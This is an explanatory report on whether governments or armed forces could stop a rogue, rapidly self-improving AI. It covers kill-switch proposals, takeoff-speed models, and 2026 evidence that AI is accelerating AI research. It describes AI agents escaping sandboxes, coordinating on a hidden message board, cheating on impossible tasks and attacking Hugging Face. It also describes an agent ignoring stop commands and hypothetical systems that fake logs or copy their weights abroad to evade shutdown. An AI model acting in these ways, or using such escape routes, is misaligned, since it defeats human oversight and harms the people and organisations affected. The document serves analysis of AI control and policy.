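# Could a military contain a rapidly self-improving AI? The role of states in a fast takeoff

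## The argument that armed force is the last backstop

The backstop argument is that armed force could still stop an advanced AI system if all other safeguards failed. It is part of a wider debate about what governments could do if an AI system escaped its developer's control and kept improving itself. Supporters point out that software has to run on machines, which are housed in buildings on land that states control. Critics expect a government to act too late, when the AI is already running in too many places, the country depends on it too heavily, or it has become too capable for soldiers to beat.

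Suppose an AI company uses one of its systems to improve the company's own models. Over several weeks the system gets much better at this work. Then the engineers discover that it has been acting outside the limits they set and that their commands no longer stop it. They call the government, which has to decide whether to send lawyers, technicians or soldiers, where to send them, and how much damage to accept.

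Specialists call this situation loss of control, meaning that human oversight no longer constrains the AI system's actions. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether US authorities could cut an AI's electricity, distinguishes it from misuse by a person and from ordinary technical failure. In both of those cases, a court can order the owner to act. The owner of a rogue AI, one acting outside human control, may be willing to obey such an order but unable to carry it out.

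### What a government would have to stop

In this debate, self-improvement mostly means that an AI system does AI research. It writes code, runs experiments and helps train its successor, which does the same work better or faster and helps train the next one. The mathematician Irving John Good described this process in 1965, in a passage that appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The backstop argument is about what happens if the machine is not that docile.

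Writers now use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to abilities far beyond any human's. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. The resulting AI is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

A self-improving AI is physically a file. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers and letting an algorithm adjust them over months of training. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough compute (chips and computing time) can run the model. For the largest models, that usually requires a data center, a building full of specialized chips that need a lot of power and cooling.

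Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites where a system could run are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A government considering force might therefore know every building where a company could have trained a dangerous model and still have no list of the buildings where a stolen copy could run.

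"Stopping" a rogue AI can therefore mean two things. Containment is stopping it from spreading or acting further, without necessarily destroying it. Eradication is removing every working copy. If a forgotten copy sits on a disk in a locked cupboard, the AI can still be contained as long as nobody runs that copy, but it has not been eradicated. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a related distinction between catastrophic incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. The unqualified backstop argument implies that no incident will ever be of the second kind. Gruetzemacher thinks some could be, and for those recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI nobody can recapture finds fewer weak points to attack.

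States have several ways to stop an AI, and armed force is the bluntest. Police can enter a building with a warrant and seize machines. Courts can order a company or a data center operator to switch a system off. Military and intelligence cyber units can break into computers, including those abroad, and disable what is running on them. Armed forces can occupy a site or bomb it. Emergency powers, which many legal systems give the executive for wars and disasters, let a government skip some of the usual steps. Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses to a rogue AI in six levels, from monitoring by the developer to cutting a site off from the electrical grid, and bombing the site would be a seventh. They put the grid last because cutting it is the least precise and costliest of the six measures, and they still call it a "weak backstop" at best.

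### The case for relying on force

In its strongest form, the argument is that a government willing to accept the consequences can always shut an AI system down, because the system is a physical process. It needs chips, electricity and cooling, and for now it needs people to maintain them. Every chip sits on some state's territory or within range of some state's weapons. That state can cut the cable, or seize or destroy the building, and software cannot run on a chip that no longer works, however intelligent it is.

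The physical half of this argument has decent support. A 2024 report by researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI, described the compute used for AI as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. This means that outsiders can find it, deny people the use of it and count it. The researchers added that very few firms make the chips. They were proposing ways to govern AI infrastructure, not military action, but soldiers could also find the sites that inspectors can find.

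Steckler (2026) defends the military half of this argument in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He notes that the US armed forces have more than two million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate most of this equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

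This argument gives strong reason to doubt that an AI could defeat an army, but weaker reason to think that an army could stop an AI. Even if no AI could defeat the troops, they may not know where to go.

Pulling the plug works on a small scale. In early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), an AI agent belonging to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that such agents behave, started wiping large numbers of messages from her inbox. She told it several times to stop, without effect, and finally shut it down herself, much as if she had pulled its plug. Her case was easy because she saw the trouble as it happened, needed nobody's permission, had access to the agent and lost little by stopping it. A government facing the AI company's phone call might have none of these advantages.

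### Who relies on the argument

The best-known person to have used this argument is Donald Trump. In 2026 he said of robots that we "always have something to stop them", and he imagined "a little gear" that would switch off one he did not like. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, took the remark as a hint at the emergency brakes that AI companies are now building, but added that there is no single plug to pull because a strong AI system runs across many computers. Trump has also dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. The two positions are broadly consistent, since someone who is sure that AI can be switched off has less reason to fear it.

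On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Despite the name, it is a committee of officials. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related breaches and system failures, and recommending how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. The committee has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role.

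*Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) is an op-ed in The Hill addressed to this committee by Rob Wasinger, who worked on Trump's 2016 transition, and Jianli Yang, a former Chinese political prisoner. It proposes a three-part system against "extinction-level AI incidents." The first part is national early warning, with mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. The second is emergency shutdown at home. Data centers have backup generators, so cutting grid power would not be enough. Wasinger and Yang would therefore require operators to shut down their on-site power on a lawful order, and they want chips built with features that can verify their location and disable them. The third is an "international emergency firewall" to isolate American networks from a dangerous AI abroad, together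 with a crisis channel to Beijing.

Wasinger and Yang make a more careful claim than "we can always pull the plug". They believe the United States does not yet have a last-resort defense, but could have one if Congress defined the triggers and authorities beforehand and somebody tested the machinery. Their plan involves no soldiers. For an AI on foreign soil, they propose isolating American networks from it, which would only partly contain the AI and would leave it running.

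Legislators have drafted narrower versions. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, describes a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of certain advanced systems to be able to shut them down at any time. Developers could first slow a system or restrict its access, and in a catastrophic emergency the Secretary of Homeland Security, with other agencies, could order them to intervene. This would give the government serious power over private firms. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch but leave this last safeguard mainly to the companies, which are competing with one another. In a published call for a kill switch, Lieu's office treats that summer's incidents, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at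 the AI platform Hugging Face, as warning shots.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the switch more as a set of procedures for quickly halting the development and use of advanced AI than as a physical device. Most serious proposals have moved toward this approach. Like the backstop argument, they assume that the AI can still be reached and switched off when the order is given.

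### Who rejects it

The oldest objection, that people may act too slowly to control a machine, comes from Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics. He warned that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, and compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

In a 2015 TED talk, which a reader of the forum LessWrong quoted at length in *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons why people might be unable to switch off a superintelligent AI. The first was that they may have grown dependent on it, and he asked where the off switch to the internet was. The second was that it would anticipate threats and plan around them. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched off humanity, though they had reasons to, and answered that humans are an intelligent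 adversary who can do this kind of planning, which a superintelligent agent would do much better.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that physical strength does not settle such a contest. It is weaker as a forecast, because chimpanzees did not build the first humans, had no access to their food supply and never discussed how to deal with them. Bostrom's conclusion about the off switch was only that people should not be confident that they have this under control. International Business Times' *AI expert Nick Bostrom* considerably overstated this as a claim that the first AI to surpass humans will be impossible to switch off.

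In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute liken a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the book's website, they argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere, perhaps in a rogue state's data center or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. They add that companies are slow to switch off a product that earns them money.

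Yet Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to use their power, and soon. They write in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* that training modern AI takes enormous data centers and very specialized chips, and that as of 2025 only a few manufacturers made such chips, with key machinery from a single Dutch firm, ASML. States could therefore cut off the supply. The backstop argument depends on the same physical facts, but Yudkowsky and Soares think these facts help governments before anyone builds a superintelligence and are of little use to them afterwards.

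Kraus, reviewing the book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The AI in the book's story gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus sees each as a place where people could have made escape harder. A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. This is a fair reply to the claim that doom is certain, but it gives less support to relying on force alone, since most of the remedies Kraus lists, such as tighter security at AI companies and closer monitoring of AI systems, have to be in place before the emergency.

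Doubts have also come from inside the armed forces. In about 2017, Patrick Sullivan, then a US Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, that a superintelligence would find ways around any physical or digital barrier and that people should probably not try to unplug it. He still wanted military strategy to include hedges against hostile AI. In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) expected humans to have great difficulty containing such an intellect and complained that there was no serious military debate about machines able to run whole defense departments better than any person. Neither officers nor their critics had much evidence at the time, and both articles rest on the definition of a superintelligence.

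### The five premises

Put together, these disputes show what has to be true for the argument to work. It needs five premises:

1. The government notices in time that an AI system is out of control.
2. Someone with authority decides in time to act.
3. The government can find and reach whatever the AI runs on.
4. Destroying it hurts the AI more than it hurts people.
5. The armed forces still obey humans, and are still stronger than the AI.

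Noticing a threat is hard when the AI supplies some of the evidence. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a rogue agent spends weeks feeding false logs to the firm that deployed it, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Deciding whether to act is also hard, because officials may see the same alarming report and disagree about whether it justifies an order that no one has ever given.

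Whether a government can shut down the AI depends on how the system is set up. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales quoted by NDTV, considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice for a centralized system entirely under its operator's control. Shutdown becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

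The premise about harm gets less attention than it should. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that as institutions and businesses build AI into their work, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate functions, at "enormous" cost. A government could therefore be afraid to shut an AI down even if it had a reliable way to do so.

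The premise about the armed forces assumes both that they are stronger than the AI and that they would obey their officers, and either assumption could be false on its own. An army might be stronger on paper but run on software that the AI controls. Or every soldier might obey orders, but the AI might have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all others.

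A single failure can defeat a military response even when everything else goes well. Suppose that, at the company whose system has stopped responding, the engineers raise the alarm the same afternoon and the president signs an order within the hour. The data center serves no hospitals or banks, and loyal troops destroy the building by midnight. But the night before, the system had copied its weights to rented servers in another country. The military operation has succeeded, but the AI is still running. If the copies had spread like a computer worm, a program that reproduces itself from machine to machine, the government would have to interrupt all of them simultaneously, device by device, as Papernot puts it.

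The argument needs all five premises to hold, so fair confidence in each does not add up to much confidence in the whole. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding and the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But the premises are surely not independent. A capable system can deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, and Colgan and colleagues observe that an adversarial system would try to make several safeguards fail at once. If the five premises always held or failed together, the chance that all hold would rise to 80 percent. The other 20 percent, however, would be the cases with the most capable systems, for which people most wanted a backstop.

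None of this shows that an AI would win. Steckler applies the same reasoning to stories of AI takeover, which also require many unlikely steps in sequence. Both arguments could fail, leaving a rogue AI that cannot defeat any government but that no government can eradicate. The realistic aim would then be containment, possibly for years.

The first two premises depend explicitly on time. The others depend on it less obviously, since an AI that has longer to act can copy itself further and people have longer to become dependent on it. Wasinger and Yang write that a real threat may unfold in "hours, not weeks", but they give no grounds for the estimate. A government planning its response would want some, because a court order that takes three days is quick if the AI needs a year to become dangerous but useless if it needs an afternoon.

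## How fast a takeoff might be

Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last range from seconds to centuries, partly because people disagree about how AI research works and partly because they are timing different things. The range matters to a government that plans to use force, because a plan that needs two months of preparation would work in some of these takeoffs and fail in others.

### What counts as fast

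I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 but did not say how long it would last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a takeoff of days would leave people almost no chance to deliberate, so everything would depend on what they had already prepared. A takeoff of eight months is fast by today's one-year standard but moderate by Bostrom's.

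In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean very rapid growth. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at about 3 percent a year the world economy needs more than twenty years to double.

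The two measures can give different results. Suppose an AI company's system becomes superintelligent over one summer and the company keeps it in-house. By Bostrom's measure the takeoff is over, but the economic statistics for that summer look normal. A government that watched only the economy would learn how fast the takeoff was only after it had ended.

### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, and their disagreement still shapes the debate. Yudkowsky expected a single project to build an AI that could improve its own design. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next, so it could get far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone copied its advances. Hanson answered that progress has nearly always come from many small innovations, spread over many firms that trade with and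 copy one another, and he expected the same of AI. He thought the economy might one day double in weeks, but he doubted that one project could achieve such growth alone.

For a state, this dispute is partly about how many projects it would have to stop. If Yudkowsky is right, there is only one, perhaps in a handful of buildings, but the state has very little time between the first warning and a system that nobody can match. If Hanson is right, the state gets more warning and has capable AI of its own to help, but the dangerous abilities are spread over many companies, so a single raid would not end the danger.

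Neither man had much data about AI systems that do AI research, because no such systems existed yet. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, counts Yudkowsky's later case for a fast takeoff and Christiano's for a slow one among the "qualitative arguments or oversimplified calculations" that made up much of the field. A few groups have since tried to do the calculations properly.

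### The software feedback loop

Much of this work is about a software intelligence explosion, a takeoff in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. It could start sooner than a takeoff that needs new hardware, because nobody has to build a chip factory first. Suppose that a company has AI that can do all of its researchers' work. The loop would then run as follows:

1. Copies of the AI think of changes to the company's algorithms and training data.
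2. They test these changes in experiments, many of them on small models.
3. They train a new model that combines the changes that worked, on the same chips as before.
4. The new model is more capable, thinks faster or costs less to run, so the same chips now do more research.
5. The new model takes over the research and starts again.

Each round of self-improvement adds research labor, which shortens the next round. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and forecasters express the balance between them with a number called r.

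The number r is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work people and AIs have put into the problem so far, doubles. Software quality has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good.

In the simplest version of the model, the supply of research labor grows in proportion to software quality. At r = 2, each doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the better software also supplies twice as much labor, so the doubling takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long. For any r, the factor is 2^(1/r − 1), so successive doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

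Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, then take about 3.3 months at r = 2, 6.3 months at r = 1.2 and 53 months at r = 0.7.

The most detailed study of this loop, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), multiplies the exponent by a second number, p, which gives 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The number p measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At p = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and the formula is the simple one above. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is only 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by about 23 percent. They put it this low because researchers working in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work, and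 because the compute for their experiments has not grown.

| r | Ten doublings at p = 1 | Ten doublings at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.7 | 53 months | 15.4 months |

The lower p slows the explosive cases but makes the slow case much faster. This is because r combines the usefulness of extra labor with the rate at which improvements get harder to find. If extra labor is less useful and r is still 0.7, the difficulty of finding improvements must be rising more slowly than the simple formula implies. So r alone determines whether progress speeds up, but the length of a takeoff also depends on p.

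Both versions also hold r constant, so they set no limit on improvement. At r = 2 in the simple version, an infinite number of doublings would take 3.4 months, which cannot be right. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r fall with every doubling until it reaches zero when software is as good as physically possible. The formula also doesn't specify how long the first doubling takes, and the length of every later doubling is proportional to it. If the first takes two weeks instead of a month, the whole takeoff takes half as long.

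### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant from then on. Nobody knows the right values for the main quantities, so they run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
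|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling takes about eleven days.

In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60 and 20 percent and advise against trusting more than one digit. The figures for the same amounts of progress within four months were 41 and 12 percent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace. About half of that pace came from adding compute, so to get three years of progress from software alone, the AI researchers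 have to make six years' worth of software improvements.

GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent, came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out three years before the reasoning model o3. A jump of this size would start from systems that already match top human experts at AI research, and Davidson and Houlden expect it to end with AI that is far better than people in many fields. They do not expect progress to be 30 times faster than today over a whole year unless someone discovers a fundamentally new approach. Their results therefore support a fast takeoff in the current sense, but give little support to Bostrom's version, which takes minutes, hours or days.

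The weakest part of the calculation is r. Davidson and Houlden started with a study of computer vision by the research institute Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and then to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. Next, they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines for discovering new methods. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because improvements would get harder to find as software approached its limits.

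Each of these steps is reasonable, but several are guesses, and an error of 20 percent in one of them could push the median estimate of r below 1. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40 percent chance that r is below 1. In that case progress would still jump when the AI researchers arrived, but it would then gradually slow down.

### Two other models

The AI Futures Project builds its forecast around what it calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In its model, AI first automates all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste and can do AI research without people, and finally improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the group assumes the company's compute keeps growing.

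The December 2025 version of the model, run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 26 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In the median case, better research taste alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of the runs the doublings got faster.

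Lifland's 26 percent and Forethought's 60 percent are estimates of different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that he is twice as skeptical. His forecast covers the period from when AI can do the coding, but people still direct the research, until superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden start later, after full automation, and ask how much progress happens within a year, whether or not it reaches superintelligence.

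The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added the time it takes to train each new model, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. In a quarter of his simulations, one forecaster also allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The forecasters clarified that they assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can. Their estimates of how long a takeoff would last therefore assume no government interference.

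Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the AI Futures model too complicated and wrote a smaller one in about 15 hours. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes his model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that the work left to people limits the pace. Human labor becomes ten times as productive when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, and a hundred times as productive at 99 percent. His median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, and in most of his simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

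Kwa says that his model forecasts when automation will arrive, not how fast the takeoff after it would be. The model still matters for the backstop argument, because in it AI becomes enormously capable without an explosion. A government could have several years of steadily faster progress in which to prepare, but no single month when the danger became obvious.

### Do experiments hold AI back?

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. Experiments need chips, and the number of chips does not grow in a software intelligence explosion. A thousand brilliant chemists sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it. For such reasons, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose 2025 work Davidson and Houlden cite, doubted that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

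Davidson and Houlden's calculation already includes some of this effect. Their 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, amount to 900 times as much research labor. In a simple economic model with their median values, this yields only a 15-fold speed-up, and they chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious. But they assume that enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute, which skeptics reject.

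Economists use a number to describe how well one input can replace another, and the disagreement is over its value. At zero, which Davidson and Houlden assume, more labor always helps. Below zero, labor alone can raise output only up to a limit. Kwa reports a median of −0.15 for the AI Futures Project. If labor and compute count equally, unlimited labor could then raise research output about a hundredfold. At −2 it could raise output by only about 40 percent, so two forecasters who agree on how clever the AI researchers will be could still disagree this much about what they would achieve.

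The evidence about this number is thin. AI 2027 asked AI researchers how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the compute, and they said about 40 percent. In another survey, five researchers estimated how much many AI colleagues would speed up overall AI progress, with answers ranging from 2 to 20 times. The people in both surveys know the work well, but none of them has had such colleagues.

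Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI with better research taste would waste fewer experiments. Lifland adds that a company with nearly unlimited labor could move to kinds of research that need less compute. Davidson and Houlden point out that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Because these runs have grown along with the supply of chips, companies have never been able to do many more such experiments than before, yet software has still improved.

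Even with plenty of chips, some steps have to wait for others. A researcher needs the result of one experiment to choose the next, and thinking 30 times faster does not make a training run finish 30 times sooner. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* (2026) makes the related point that limits on parallel work could delay an intelligence explosion even after AI has automated the research. Physical construction is slower still, so factories and robots built by AI matter more for a longer takeoff.

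Training time is a good argument against Bostrom's fast takeoff. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that rate, a one-week takeoff would be over before the company had trained one new model. The argument is weaker against a takeoff of a year, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, their results hardly changed.

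### What the measurements show so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 23 percent without help in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, but they succeeded only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

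OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's newest models, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

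OpenAI's figures are better evidence about when the loop could start than about the value of r. A success rate measures how much human work the agents can replace, whereas r measures how much the software improves for a given amount of work, whoever does it. If agents succeeded at every task but r was 0.7, progress would jump once and then slow down. Even if r were 2, agents that failed at half their tasks would leave work for people to do, and that would delay the loop.

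By that standard, the loop had not closed in 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company's earlier report from September 2026, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

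Evidence about the agents' judgment is mixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents got six days and thousands of dollars in computing credits to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents had thought of directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data and gave up their most ambitious goals within a day. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, however, cites early results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Both findings could be right, because companies can train AI much more easily on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended research. But the first test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that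 AI had written the submissions.

A more direct measure is how fast the models improve. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded on November 5, 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to a quote in the Indian Express. It attributed very roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding.

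This is the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has real gaps. The benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

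AI progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop, because an invention can raise the pace once without making the next invention any easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a far higher number than METR's. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. At Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, twelve times as much parallel labor would speed up software progress only about 2.1 times. If the polls are roughly right, progress is accelerating even though bottlenecks limit the gains.

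A doubled pace does not show whether r is above 1, because the loop would start with a jump either way. After that, the pace would keep rising with compute fixed only if r were above 1. Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding compute, so outsiders cannot observe this directly.

The report still changed forecasters' minds. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland moved his median date for AI that can do all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the AI Futures forecasters all now thought such AI was likely in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Together, these forecast dates imply that the step from automated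 AI research to much broader abilities could well take less than a year.

Christiano, long the leading advocate of a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half and warns against plans that work only if everything happens that year.

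### A takeoff outside the company

All these models describe a leading AI company using its own chips. An escaped rogue AI would have only the compute it could steal, rent or borrow. That might be enough for it to keep running, but not to keep improving at the same pace.

Davidson and Houlden's equations give a rough idea of the difference. At their median values, the pace of software progress is proportional to the amount of AI labor times the compute for experiments, each raised to the power of 0.3. A copy that escaped with a hundredth of the company's compute could run a hundredth as many AI researchers and experiments, so it would improve at 0.01^0.6, or about 6 percent, of the pace it could have kept up inside the company. If the company's pace were eight times what it was when people did the research, which is the median speed-up, the escaped copy would improve only about half as fast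 as software did then. With a tenth of the compute, it would improve at about a quarter of the company's pace. Davidson and Houlden did not design their equations for an escaped copy, which might also make progress by stealing the company's later models.

Wasinger and Yang warn of a threat that unfolds in "hours, not weeks". They could be right about an escape or a cyberattack, which need no self-improvement, but hours are far too short for a takeoff in any of these models. A rogue system would improve fastest if it stayed in the company's data center, with all the company's chips, and gave its operators no reason to switch it off.

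## Whether a government would notice and decide in time

A government can only use force against an AI that it knows about. Shutting one down takes four steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out that an AI is behind it and whose AI it is (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (execution). Nobody has timed these steps in a real takeoff, but in 2026 AI agents escaped their developers' control several times on a small scale, and the published dates show which steps took the most time.

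### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

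OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to stop this. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline that day, fixed the security holes they knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

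On Saturday, July 11, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face noticed within days, using AI-assisted monitoring. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model had attacked it.

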